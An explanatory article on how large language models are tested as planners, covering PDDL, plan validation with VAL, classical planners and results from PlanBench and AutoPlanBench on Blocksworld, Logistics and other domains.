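# Language models as planners: what AutoPlanBench, ALFWorld and other planning benchmarks show

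## Planning tasks, plans and how a plan is checked

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with finding sequences of actions that reach a goal. A planning program receives a description of the current situation, a goal and a list of possible actions. Researchers have built such programs for spacecraft control, planetary rovers and deliveries between cities, and have compared them at the International Planning Competition since 1998.

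Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly by predicting the next word in large amounts of text. When asked for a plan, they write something that reads like one, but its steps may not work. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) warn in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* that human judges tend to be too lenient with plausible plans. They therefore used the planning field's own formal tasks and checking tools, as many others have. According to the review by Chiari, Putelli and colleagues (2025), *On Planning Through LLMs*, the typical study gives the model a formal task and asks for a plan, but studies differ considerably in what other information they give the model and how they score the answer.

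### What a planning task contains

A planning task consists of a set of objects, a starting state, a goal and the available actions. In Blocksworld, a common toy example, the objects are blocks, which sit on a table or are held by a hand that can hold one block at a time. A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment, for instance that block c is on block a, or that block b is clear (nothing sits on it and the hand is not holding it). The goal is also a set of facts, usually a partial one. It may require a to be on b without specifying where the other blocks end up. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before an agent can take it, and effects, the facts that it makes true or false.

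Planners need all this in a form they can read. Drew McDermott released the Planning Domain Definition Language, PDDL, in 1998, and it became the standard. A PDDL task comes in two files, as Fox and Long (2011), in *PDDL2.1*, explain: a domain file with the kinds of facts and the actions, and a problem file with the particular objects, starting state and goal. One domain file can go with any number of problem files. McDermott's motto for the language was "physics, not advice", so the files describe how the world behaves and give no hints about how to solve anything. Here is the Blocksworld action for picking a block up off the table:

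```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (ontable ?x) (clear ?x))
  :effect (and (not (handempty)) (not (ontable ?x))
               (not (clear ?x)) (holding ?x)))
```

The variable `?x` stands for any block. The hand must be empty, and the block must be on the table and clear. Afterwards, the hand holds the block, and the three facts in the precondition are no longer true.

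The version of Blocksworld that Valmeekam and colleagues give to language models has three more actions. *Put-down* places the held block on the table. *Stack* places it on a clear block, which is then no longer clear. *Unstack* lifts a clear block off the one beneath it, which becomes clear. With three blocks, the four action descriptions yield 18 concrete actions, excluding those where a block is stacked on itself.

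### What makes a plan valid

Hoffmann and Nebel (2011), in *The FF Planning System*, give the definition in a few lines. A state S is a set of facts. An action o has three sets of facts: its preconditions pre(o), the facts add(o) that it makes true and the facts del(o) that it makes false. The result of taking o in S is

```
Result(S, o) = (S ∪ add(o)) − del(o)    if pre(o) ⊆ S
Result(S, o) = undefined                otherwise
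```

An action can be applied if all its preconditions are among the current facts. Applying it adds new facts and removes the ones it makes false. The first action in a sequence applies to the starting state, and each later action applies to the state left by the one before it. The sequence is a valid plan if the final state contains every fact in the goal. The definition allows no partial credit, because a single action with an unmet precondition leaves the result undefined, whatever actions follow.

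For example, in one small puzzle, block c sits on block a, block b is alone on the table, and the goal is to build a tower with a on b and b on c.

```
(:objects a b c)
(:init (handempty) (ontable a) (ontable b) (on c a)
       (clear b) (clear c))
(:goal (and (on a b) (on b c)))
```

This six-step plan solves it:

| Step | Action | Preconditions (all hold) | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | c on a; a and b on the table; b and c clear; hand empty |
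| 1 | unstack c from a | c on a; c clear; hand empty | holding c; a and b on the table; a and b clear |
| 2 | put down c | holding c | a, b and c on the table, all clear; hand empty |
| 3 | pick up b | b clear; b on the table; hand empty | holding b; a and c on the table; a and c clear |
| 4 | stack b on c | holding b; c clear | b on c; a and c on the table; a and b clear; hand empty |
| 5 | pick up a | a clear; a on the table; hand empty | holding a; b on c; c on the table; b clear |
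| 6 | stack a on b | holding a; b clear | a on b; b on c; c on the table; a clear; hand empty |

The last state contains both goal facts, so the plan is valid. The plan is also as short as possible, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions.

Now suppose the planner follows the order in which the file lists the goal and puts a on b first. Steps 1 and 2 stay the same. Step 3 picks up a and step 4 stacks it on b, which leaves a on b, b and c on the table, a and c clear, and the hand empty. Half of the goal now holds, so step 5 is to pick up b, which must then go on c. But a is on b, so b is not clear. The plan fails at step 5, and step 6, stacking b on c, never happens. The failed plan contains the same six actions as the valid one, in a different order. Planning researchers call this puzzle the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman. It caused problems for planners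 of the early 1970s that finished one part of a goal before starting on the next.

### The validator

A program can do this. The usual one is VAL, which the organisers of the planning competition used to check entries. It takes the domain file, the problem file and a plan. According to *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025), VAL first tests whether each action can run, given the preconditions in the files, and then compares the final state with the goal.

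Valmeekam and colleagues reproduce a session with OpenAI's GPT-4 that contains both kinds of failure. The goal was to have the red block on the yellow block and the yellow block on the blue one, and the researchers gave the model VAL's feedback after each attempt. Twice GPT-4 stacked red on yellow and then tried to pick up yellow from underneath, the same mistake as in the puzzle above. Both times VAL reported that step 9 failed because the yellow block was not clear. Another attempt contained no illegal moves but built the wrong tower.

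Since a task can have many valid plans, a checker should not compare an answer with a stored solution. *ProtoReasoning* (2025), a project that trains models on planning tasks among others, accepts any plan that passes VAL. In *PlanBench*, the first widely used planning test for language models, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-4 to put an orange block on a red one. The reference plan had four steps. GPT-4's plan had six because it also unnecessarily took the red block off a blue one, but the plan was still valid and VAL rightly accepted it.

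A validator can itself have bugs. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) raises the concern that VAL's code is hard to inspect for them, and presents a validator with a machine-checked proof of correctness. This concern is about plans in which actions take time and overlap. For tasks like Blocksworld, checking each action only requires testing whether one set contains another and then updating a set, so there is much less to get wrong.

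### How a classical planner finds a plan

Checking a plan takes little computation, but finding one can take a great deal. Planning is PSPACE-complete even in its simplest form, so no method solves every case efficiently unless some widely held beliefs in complexity theory are wrong. A classical planner, a program that takes a PDDL task and looks for a valid plan, therefore searches selectively. Fast Downward, which many studies use, starts from the initial state and explores the states that actions lead to (Helmert, *The Fast Downward Planning System*, 2011). The number of reachable states grows very quickly with the size of the task, so the planner uses a heuristic, a quick estimate of how far each state is from the goal, to decide which states to explore next.

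The planner FF computes its estimate by ignoring everything that actions make false. Hoffmann and Nebel prove that finding a plan for this simplified task takes polynomial time, and FF uses the length of that plan as the estimate. In the puzzle, the simplified task needs five actions from the start, one fewer than the real task, because the hand still counts as empty after lifting c and so never needs to put c down. After four steps of the valid plan, the estimate is 2, which is correct. After four steps of the tempting plan, it is 3, while the true distance is 6. The second estimate is too low, but FF still ranks the two states in the right order.

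Finding any valid plan is called satisficing planning. Optimal planning requires a shortest or lowest-cost plan and is usually much harder, since the planner has to rule out every better plan. Checking the result is also harder, because VAL can confirm that a plan works, but showing that no shorter one exists takes an optimal planner or a proof. Most tests of language models therefore require only satisficing plans and report coverage, the number of tasks in a set for which the system found a valid plan. Coverage also depends on the time and memory allowed. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave each classical planner 30 minutes and 8 gibibytes of memory per task and counted any task it could not solve within those limits as a failure.

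Planning researchers call a method sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Language models on their own are neither. They can present an invalid plan as correct, whereas a classical planner that runs out of time returns nothing. Checking every answer with VAL and discarding the invalid plans, as Corrêa and colleagues do, makes the combined system sound but not complete.

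Soundness matters because actions can be hard to undo. Every move in Blocksworld is reversible, so a bad plan only wastes time. But in the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can never pull them, so one wrong push into a corner can make the goal unreachable. Hoffmann and Nebel call such a state a dead end, and an agent may already be in one when it discovers the flaw in its plan.

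### Two ways to use a language model

In plan generation, the model writes the whole action sequence before any action is executed. In an action policy, it chooses one action and receives the result before choosing the next. In *Automating the Generation of Prompts for LLM-based Action Choice in PDDL Planning*, Stein, Fišer and colleagues (2023) built a simulator on top of VAL that supports both. If a policy picks an impossible action, the simulator leaves the state unchanged and reports in English which precondition was not met, and the model may try again.

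The same mistake can affect the score very differently in the two settings. Under plan generation, the tempting plan for the puzzle scores zero. Under an action policy, the model would learn at step 5 that b is not clear. It could then take a off b, put it down, and build the tower in the right order, reaching the goal at step 11 if the refused move counts as a step. Stein and colleagues cap each attempt at twice the length of a plan from a satisficing planner. If that plan has six steps, the cap is twelve and the model passes. A policy's score thus reflects the ability to recover from errors as well as to avoid them, so it should not be compared directly with a plan-generation score.

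Researchers also vary the prompt, the text that the model receives:

- Few-shot examples are solved tasks that the prompt includes before the new one. They may come from the same domain or from a different one, which gives less away.
- Chain of thought means that the model writes out intermediate reasoning before or between its actions, such as which block is in the way. The examples in the prompt usually show it how.
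- ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, applies the same idea to an action policy: the model writes a thought, takes an action, reads an observation of what happened, and repeats.

Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of reasoning before the answer, so the prompt doesn't need to include examples of such reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models that Corrêa and colleagues tested, can write up to 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning on a single task.

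Which of these methods can work also depends on whether the task is fully observed. A classical PDDL task is. The problem file lists every fact that holds at the start, and each action has exactly the effects given in the domain file, so a planner has all the information it needs to write a complete plan before acting. In a partly observed task, some facts are hidden. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, the agent may need to find a mug without knowing which cupboard holds it. It has to go and look, and a fixed list of actions written in advance is sure to succeed only if it searches everywhere.

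### Why planning suits measurement

A program can mark every plan by the same exact rules, which isn't possible for the answers to most questions people ask a language model. Researchers can also make planning tasks harder by adding objects. The Blocksworld tasks in PlanBench have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, while Corrêa and colleagues go up to 477 blocks and plans of more than a thousand steps. A short program can also generate new tasks at random, which guards against a model having seen the same task and its solution in training.

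VAL reads PDDL, so a plan written in English has to be translated before VAL can check it. In PlanBench, Valmeekam and colleagues translate with fixed templates and mark an answer as wrong if their program cannot extract a plan from it. Stein and colleagues use a second language model as the translator. With either method, the translation may change a score by a few points.

Size is only one kind of difficulty. Hoffmann and Nebel observe that in almost all the standard benchmark domains of their time, a program can in principle find some valid plan in polynomial time. In Blocksworld, putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up always works, takes at most four actions per block and needs no search. A model that has learned this method still has to track hundreds of blocks without a mistake, which is hard. But a task with 477 blocks mostly tests that accuracy,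 and gives little evidence of whether the model could solve a puzzle for which it knows no method. Generating new random tasks doesn't fix this, because the arrangement of blocks may be new but the domain and the method for solving it are decades old.

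## Fixed test sets: PlanBench from GPT-4 to the first reasoning models

PlanBench comes from a group at Arizona State University led by Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher and prominent sceptic of language models' ability to plan. The group has tested new models on it since 2022, mostly on one set of 600 Blocksworld tasks, so many models have scores on the same problems.

### How PlanBench makes and marks a task

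For each PlanBench domain, a researcher supplies a PDDL domain file, a program that generates random problem files, and a set of English templates. The classical planner, the validator and the code that assembles prompts are the same for every domain.

A Blocksworld test begins with the generator, which picks a few blocks, a random starting arrangement and a goal. The planner solves the task to provide a reference plan. The templates then turn each fact and each action into a phrase:

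```
(on blue orange)          the blue block is on top of the orange block
(unstack yellow orange)   unstack the yellow block from on top of the orange block
```

The prompt opens with the rules of the domain in English, so a model needs no prior knowledge of Blocksworld. It then shows a solved task, with one action per line and a marker at the end of the plan, followed by a new starting state and goal. The model has to continue the text with a plan for the new task. PlanBench takes the answer up to the end marker, translates it back line by line and runs the validator.

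Valmeekam and colleagues built 600 tasks for Blocksworld and 285 for Logistics, a domain in which trucks carry packages within cities and planes carry them between cities. They also made versions of both domains with the names changed. Across all test types, there are about 26,250 prompts.

### Eight types of test

PlanBench measures more than the ability to write a plan. The table gives the Blocksworld results for GPT-4 and for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022. Most rows cover 600 prompts.

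| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-4 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan generation | Write a valid plan for a new task | 34.3% | 6.8% |
| Cost-optimal planning | Write a cheapest plan, given a cost for each action | 33% | 5.8% |
| Plan verification | Decide whether a given plan is valid and, if not, name what goes wrong | 58.6% | 12% |
| Plan execution | Give the state that results from a sequence of actions | 31.8% | 0.6% |
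| Replanning | Write a new plan after an unexpected change | 48.1% | 6.6% |
| Plan generalisation | Extend a repeating pattern from the example to a new task | 28.2% | 9.8% |
| Plan reuse | Solve a task for which the first steps of the example plan are enough | 65.3% | 17% |
| Goal reformulation, reordered | Solve the example task again with its goal facts in another order | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| Goal reformulation, shortened | Solve it again with only part of the goal | 87% | 77.8% |
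| Goal reformulation, lengthened | Solve it again with a fuller goal | 58% | 60.5% |

The plan execution row helps explain the others. In that task, GPT-4 only had to apply the actions in the prompt, all of them legal, and report where the blocks ended up, but it was wrong about two times in three. A model that loses track of the blocks so often will struggle to write a valid plan, even if it has a good idea of what to do.

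The highest scores come from the goal reformulation tests, but they are weak evidence of planning ability. When only the order of the goal facts changes, the example plan in the prompt is still a valid answer, so a model could score 100% by copying it. InstructGPT did slightly better than GPT-4 on this test, although it was far behind at writing new plans.

### The record on the 600 Blocksworld tasks

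The 600 tasks have three to five blocks and need between 2 and 16 steps. In September 2024, a week after OpenAI released an early version of its first reasoning model, o1, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported scores for that version and for ten ordinary models. "LRM" stands for large reasoning model. The table shows how many of the 600 tasks selected models solved with either one worked example in the prompt or none. The last row comes from the leaderboard in the group's code repository, *LLMs and Planning*.

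| Model | Released | One example | No example |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 41 | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 206 | 210 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 289 | 356 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 170 | 213 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 346 | 329 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 284 | 376 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | | 340 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | | 587 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | | 595 |

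Progress was slow for two years. GPT-4 solved about 34% of the problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 58%, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did best among non-reasoning models, at 62.6%. OpenAI's non-reasoning models barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Then o1-preview reached 97.8%. The smaller o1-mini did no better than the best non-reasoning models, so a long chain of reasoning was not enough by itself.

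The prompt made a large difference too. Adding a worked example unexpectedly reduced the number of tasks GPT-4 Turbo solved from 241 to 138, and the number Llama 3 70B solved from 205 to 76. Because the prompt can change scores this much, a ten-point gap between two ordinary models is weak evidence that one plans better than the other.

The leaderboard has no model newer than R1, and its scores are now nearly two years old. The closest thing to an update is the 2026 revision of *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025), which reports tests of newer models on sets of 100 PlanBench tasks, run between June and September 2026. On the Blocksworld set with more than three blocks, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every task when the prompt was in PDDL, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 90%. Each model's score was the same with an English prompt whose worked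 example tracks the state after each action.

With plain English prompts, however, all eight models in the study scored 0% on that set, almost certainly because of a fault in the prompts or the marking. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 come from three different companies, yet with one worked example they also got the same figures to two decimal places on every other measure, including how many edits their plans needed. This could hardly happen unless they wrote nearly the same plans. Since these three strong models agreed on 100 answers, and nearly all of those failed at the first action, they were probably solving a different task from the one the validator was checking. Armony and colleagues also left out answers they could not parse, so their percentages cover only the remaining plans.

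Recent results from La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) are just as hard to interpret. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, they tested models on four other PlanBench sets, two of them with changed names. Without tools, Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% to 99% of each set, while GPT-5.4 solved 7% to 49%. GPT-5-mini, an older and smaller model from the same company as GPT-5.4, averaged 77%, which suggests that GPT-5.4's settings lowered its scores. The marking is also weaker than PlanBench's own, because a language model compared each plan with a reference plan.

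### Larger tasks

Because o1-preview solved nearly all of the 600 tasks, Valmeekam and colleagues also tested it on 110 larger Blocksworld tasks, with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps. It solved 23.6% of these, mostly tasks that need fewer than 28 steps. R1 later solved 53.6% of the 110 tasks.

One of o1-preview's answers shows how such a plan can go wrong. Six blocks stand in a single tower, from top to bottom d, b, f, e, c, a. The goal is a tower that reads d, b, c, a, f, e. The model wrote a plan of 22 steps, which begins:

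```
(unstack d b)
(put-down d)
(unstack b f)
(stack b c)
```

The fourth step is illegal because e is still on c. The model put b on its final neighbour too early, much as in the Sussman anomaly. If step 4 puts b on the table instead, and steps 5 and 6 (which put d back on b) are removed, the remaining 20 steps are a valid plan.

Longer plans leave more room for such slips, but o1-preview must also have made more errors per action on the larger tasks. All of the 600 small tasks need at least two actions, so its score of 97.8% implies a probability of at least 98.9% of getting each action right. At that rate, it would complete a 40-step plan 64% of the time, but its actual score was far lower.

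There are several possible reasons. The model had more blocks to keep track of, and the prompt had changed from English to PDDL, a format in which ordinary models had done worse in the group's earlier tests. The length of o1-preview's reasoning also levelled off as tasks got harder, which led Valmeekam and colleagues to suspect that OpenAI had capped it, in which case the 23.6% partly reflects the cap.

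### Tasks with no solution

A planner should also be able to report that a goal can't be reached. To test this, the researchers made 100 of the small tasks impossible by adding one fact to each goal. One goal, for instance, required c to be on d and d to be on c. Ordinary models almost never identified the tasks as unsolvable. In 27% of cases o1-preview stated that there was no solution, in 19% it returned an empty plan without explanation, and in the remaining 54% it wrote a full plan.

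o1-preview justified some of its answers by misinterpreting the problem. In one, it counted a goal fact as achieved because it had been true at some point during the plan. In another, it counted block a as being on block c because a was on b and b was on c. The prompt included the exact PDDL definitions, which rule out both interpretations.

The prompt's wording probably made the result look worse than it was, though. It told the model to find a plan and give it as a sequence of actions, and added "Do not provide anything else in your answer." A model that followed this exactly could not report that no plan exists, except perhaps by returning an empty one. The researchers counted empty plans as wrong because an empty plan is correct only when the goal already holds. Even if every empty plan was meant to report that the task was impossible, o1-preview still gave a bogus plan more than half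 the time.

This type of error matters for anyone who uses a model without a validator. On the small solvable tasks, o1-preview was right 98% of the time and never wrongly claimed that a task was impossible. A user who saw only those results would have good reason to trust its plans, and would then be misled on most of the impossible tasks.

### Cost

Running 100 tasks cost $1.80 with GPT-4 and $0.44 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but $42.12 with o1-preview. OpenAI also charged for o1-preview's hidden reasoning, and users could not control how much of it the model produced. The o1 experiments cost the group $1,897.55 in less than a week.

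Fast Downward, the classical planner, solved all 600 tasks on a personal computer. It averaged 0.265 seconds per task, against about 40 seconds for o1-preview, and unlike with o1-preview, any plan it returns is guaranteed to be correct. There was no reason to use o1-preview for a task that already existed as PDDL files. Fast Downward's advantage is smaller for tasks described in English, since someone or something has to write the PDDL files first.

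The price gap also affects which comparisons between models are fair. For the cost of one answer from o1-preview, a user could have asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 95 times and checked each answer with VAL until one passed. In the later journal version of the study, *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2025) include a case study in which other ways of using more computation did as well as o1 at the same price. They call accuracy alone a "misleading and incomplete" measure. These are 2024 prices, but the point still holds for any model that can use more or less computation on a task.

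### The argument that language models retrieve plans

Kambhampati's group saw the ordinary models' scores as support for their view that these models produce text by "approximate retrieval", meaning they put together something close to their training data without working out what each action does to the state. This would explain why their plans read well but fail when executed, and why models seemed to plan well in earlier studies about everyday activities such as cooking. The internet has many descriptions of how to make breakfast, so a good plan for breakfast is weak evidence of planning.

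The group argued further that if a model really worked from the rules in the prompt, changing the names would make no difference, but no ordinary model solved even 5% of the tasks once misleading words replaced the usual ones. It also argued that an ordinary model's running time depends on the length of its answer, so a ten-step plan takes about as long to write for a hard task as for an easy one. Planning in general is PSPACE-complete, so a system that always does the same amount of computation cannot solve every case.

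The computation argument is sound, but it does not explain the Blocksworld scores. Putting every block on the table and then rebuilding the stacks needs no search, so a model could in principle do it with a fixed amount of work per action. GPT-4's Blocksworld failures look more like errors in tracking where the blocks are, as in the plan execution test.

Literal retrieval is also unlikely to explain a score of 62.6% on randomly generated tasks. If retrieval instead means adapting patterns learned from many similar texts, the claim is hard to refute with ordinary Blocksworld scores, because any skill learned from text would fit that description. The claim leads to a clear prediction only for renamed tasks, so experiments on those matter more to this dispute than the scores on the 600 tasks.

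The argument about computation is weaker for reasoning models, since they can write more reasoning for a harder task. Valmeekam and colleagues accepted this. They described o1 as an "approximate reasoner" and guessed that OpenAI had trained it by trial and error on chains of reasoning, as the program AlphaGo learned to choose moves in Go. They still held that its gains were not robust, citing its performance on larger tasks and impossible ones.

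The evidence for that was soon out of date. Within months, R1 more than doubled o1-preview's score on the larger tasks, and *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) found that newer reasoning models could solve many newly generated tasks. The claim that language models cannot plan was a reasonable summary of the results until September 2024. It now holds only for models that answer without reasoning first, though even a reasoning model's plan is not guaranteed to be correct.

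### What a nearly solved test can show

On the 600 tasks, o1-preview made 13 errors and R1 about 5. A difference of eight tasks is on the edge of what chance could produce, so it is only weak evidence that R1 is better. The gap is much clearer on the 110 larger tasks, where o1-preview solved 26 and R1 solved 59. When models solve nearly every task, a few parsing errors can also affect the comparison as much as real differences between the models.

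The tasks are also so few and simple that a model could have trained on close copies. Three blocks can be arranged on a table in only 13 ways, four in 73 and five in 501, while ten can be arranged in about 59 million. A developer who wants training data can generate thousands of Blocksworld tasks and have a planner solve them for free. The test is also public. A collection at Stanford University contains 11,076 PlanBench items from Valmeekam and colleagues, with the prompts, the models' answers and the verdicts on those answers. There is no evidence that o1 or R1 trained on these particular tasks, but a score of 99% does not rule it out.

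Valmeekam and colleagues themselves warned that results on a static test set give only an upper bound on performance. A model that solves all 600 tasks may fail with ten blocks, in another domain or when the names are changed. Low scores are more informative, because a model that cannot stack five blocks when the rules are in the prompt is unlikely to solve a harder task. The set is still informative in this way for small models. In the 2026 tests by Armony and colleagues, Google's Gemma 4 12B solved at most 8% of the Blocksworld tasks with more than three blocks, whichever prompt they used.

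## Automatic conversion of many domains: what AutoPlanBench did and found

PlanBench needs a person to write English templates for every domain. By 2023 Kambhampati's group had written them for Blocksworld, Logistics and Depot, but three domains are a narrow basis for claims about planning in general. *AutoPlanBench* (Stein, Fišer and colleagues, 2023) had a language model write the English instead, and tested GPT-4 on 12 domains. In 2025 Stein and colleagues presented an extended version at ICAPS, the main academic conference on automated planning. The new version uses GPT-4o and adds a thirteenth domain and 675 tasks from past planning competitions.

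### From PDDL to English and back

The conversion starts with predicates, the patterns that PDDL uses for facts, such as `(at ?obj ?loc)`. A language model receives an instruction, one predicate to convert, and seven worked examples, which are the same for every domain. It returns an English snippet with slots for the objects, in this case `{?obj} is at {?loc}`. A program checks that the snippet contains every variable in the right brackets, and if it doesn't, the model gets one chance to correct it.

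Actions come next. This is the Logistics action for driving a truck:

```
(:action drive-truck
  :parameters (?truck ?l-from ?l-to ?city)
  :precondition (and (truck ?truck) (city ?city)
                     (location ?l-from) (location ?l-to)
                     (at ?truck ?l-from)
                     (in-city ?l-from ?city) (in-city ?l-to ?city))
  :effect (and (not (at ?truck ?l-from)) (at ?truck ?l-to)))
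```

The model receives the action's name and variables, along with its preconditions and effects in English, which a program assembles from the predicate snippets. Without the preconditions and effects, the model could confuse the variables. If the PDDL file called the two places `?l1` and `?l2`, nothing else would show which one the truck leaves. The model's snippet for this action begins `drive truck {?truck} from location {?l-from} in city {?city}` and ends with the destination. This puts the city in the middle, although it is the last parameter in the PDDL. One of the four examples in the prompt also reorders the parameters, so that the model does not assume it has to keep their order.

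A program then assembles the description from the snippets using fixed rules. It lists the actions, states the preconditions and effects of each one, and describes the starting state and the goal. Where the file gives types, it also names objects after them, so `t0` becomes `truck_0`. Because the rules are fixed, no precondition or effect can go missing, even if a snippet is poorly worded.

Suppose truck_0 is at location_0, and the goal is to move a package there from location_1 in the same city. The truck has to drive to location_1, load the package, drive back and unload it. The model under test writes the first of these actions as an English sentence. A second language model call, whose prompt lists the domain's actions in both English and PDDL, translates the sentence into `(drive-truck truck_0 location_0 location_1 city_0)`. The simulator then uses VAL to check the preconditions, moves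 the truck, and reports in English that the truck has made the trip. If the model repeated the action, the simulator would reject it and report that truck_0 is not at location_0.

### Four ways of using the model

The researchers compared four setups, which differ in whether the model writes thoughts and whether it gets feedback:

| | No written thoughts | Written thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plan at once | Basic | Chain of thought |
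| One action at a time, with feedback | Act | ReAct |

Every prompt contains the English description of the domain and one solved example from it, usually with a plan of about five steps. Chain of thought and ReAct also need example thoughts. The researchers wrote these by hand for one Logistics task, and GPT-4o wrote similar ones for the other domains.

In Act and ReAct, each new prompt contains all the model's earlier outputs and the simulator's replies. The model can also ask to look around, and the simulator then describes the current state. A run ends when the simulator detects that the goal has been met or when the model reaches the step limit.

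### Results on 260 small tasks

The main test has 20 tasks in each of 13 domains. In every domain except Beluga, the shortest plan for each task has between 3 and 20 actions. The table shows how many of the 20 tasks GPT-4o solved in each setup, averaged over five runs.

| Domain | What the task involves | Basic | Chain of thought | Act | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearranging stacks of blocks | 13 | 15 | 17 | 18 |
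| Logistics | Delivering packages by truck and plane | 5 | 10 | 16 | 19 |
| Depot | Moving crates with trucks and hoists | 0 | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| Beluga | A domain published after GPT-4o's training | 4 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Ferry | Carrying cars one at a time | 7 | 12 | 14 | 18 |
| Floortile | Painting floor tiles in two colours | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goldminer | Clearing rock to reach gold | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Grid | Carrying keys past locked places | 8 | 6 | 16 | 18 |
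| Grippers | Carrying balls between rooms | 9 | 17 | 17 | 20 |
| Movie | Buying snacks, then rewinding a film | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Rovers | Taking samples and pictures on a planet | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Satellite | Pointing instruments and taking images | 14 | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| Visitall | Visiting every required place on a grid | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Total (of 260) | | 100 | 125 | 174 | 194 |

Feedback made the largest difference. It added 74 solved tasks when the model wrote no thoughts and 69 when it did. Written thoughts added 25 solved tasks without feedback and 20 with it. The gains varied by domain. In Rovers, GPT-4o wrote no valid plans with or without thoughts, but it solved 18 of the 20 tasks when it acted step by step.

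A program that chose at random among the currently possible actions solved only 13 tasks, most of them in Visitall. This is strong evidence that GPT-4o's choices reflect the task, especially as the model had to work out for itself which actions were possible. GPT-4o also solved 9 Beluga tasks with ReAct, where random choice solved none, so its success doesn't depend entirely on having read about a domain in training.

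Classical planners did much better. Breadth-first search, which explores states in order of their distance from the start, solved 258 of the 260 tasks. An optimal planner solved 240, failing only on Beluga, and a satisficing planner that uses the FF heuristic solved all 260. Each of the three averaged at most six seconds per task. These tasks are easy by the standards of planning research, but GPT-4o still failed on a quarter of them in its best setup.

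### How much the wording matters

To check whether automatic conversion produces worse prompts than a person would write, AutoPlanBench compared the two in the three domains with hand-written descriptions. Out of 60 tasks, the automatic prompts led to 18, 30, 38 and 50 solved tasks in the four setups, and the hand-written ones to 21, 25, 40 and 45. The differences are small and go both ways. The largest gap in a single domain was in Logistics with ReAct, where the automatic prompts led to 19 solved tasks and the hand-written ones to 12, even though the hand-written description contains extra information, such as that all places in a city are connected.

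The researchers also tried the raw PDDL files and a crude template that would describe a truck and its location as being "in relation 'at'". They tested these two formats only without written thoughts, because they saw no clear way to write comparable thoughts for them.

| Prompt | Basic | Act |
|---|---|---|
| English from the language model | 100 | 174 |
| Raw PDDL | 106 | 156 |
| Crude template | 75 | 152 |

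In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o did no better with English than with PDDL when it wrote whole plans, but in Act it solved 18 more of the 260 tasks with English. The 2024 workshop version of the study had found a much larger gap in Act, where GPT-4 solved 147 of 240 tasks with English prompts and 87 with PDDL, and it concluded that models like GPT-4 work better with English. In that experiment, however, the simulator gave the reason for refusing an action only when the prompts were in English. With PDDL prompts, it reported only that the action was not applicable. The 2025 experiments gave the reason in both cases, which probably explains part of the smaller gap, and the change of model may explain some of it too. When GPT-4 wrote whole plans without feedback, it solved 60 tasks from English and 55 from PDDL.

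### Larger tasks and competition tasks

To find out how far the method scales, the researchers generated 80 larger tasks in four domains where ReAct had done very well. They chose sizes around the point where breadth-first search or the optimal planner began to exceed the limits of 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory.

| Domain (20 tasks each) | Chain of thought | ReAct | Breadth-first search | Optimal planner | Satisficing planner |
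|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 3 | 14 | 12 | 19 | 20 |
| Ferry | 0 | 15 | 8 | 13 | 20 |
| Grippers | 12 | 19 | 10 | 8 | 20 |
| Visitall | 2 | 18 | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| Total (of 80) | 17 | 66 | 40 | 58 | 80 |

Stein and colleagues stress that ReAct solved more tasks than a state-of-the-art optimal planner in Ferry and Grippers, without doing any search. The comparison favours ReAct, which only has to reach the goal, while the optimal planner has to find a shortest plan. The researchers also chose domains that suited ReAct and problem sizes at which the optimal planner was starting to struggle. The satisficing planner is the fairer comparison, and it solved all 80 tasks, as the researchers acknowledge.

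Ferry and Grippers can be solved by repeating a simple routine for each car or ball. GPT-4o could keep such a routine going over many steps when it received feedback, but mostly could not without it. Writing out its thoughts hurt its performance on these tasks, as it solved 17 with chain of thought and 29 with Basic.

The 675 competition tasks come from 41 sets. Chain of thought solved 66 tasks, ReAct 179, breadth-first search 412, the optimal planner 441 and the satisficing planner all 675. The satisficing planner solved every task because the researchers had removed those it could not solve in 30 minutes. In 15 of the sets they also kept only tasks that breadth-first search could solve, because running GPT-4o on the full sets would have cost more than $150 per domain. This selection removed harder tasks, so GPT-4o would solve a smaller share of all competition tasks than the 27% it solved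 here with ReAct.

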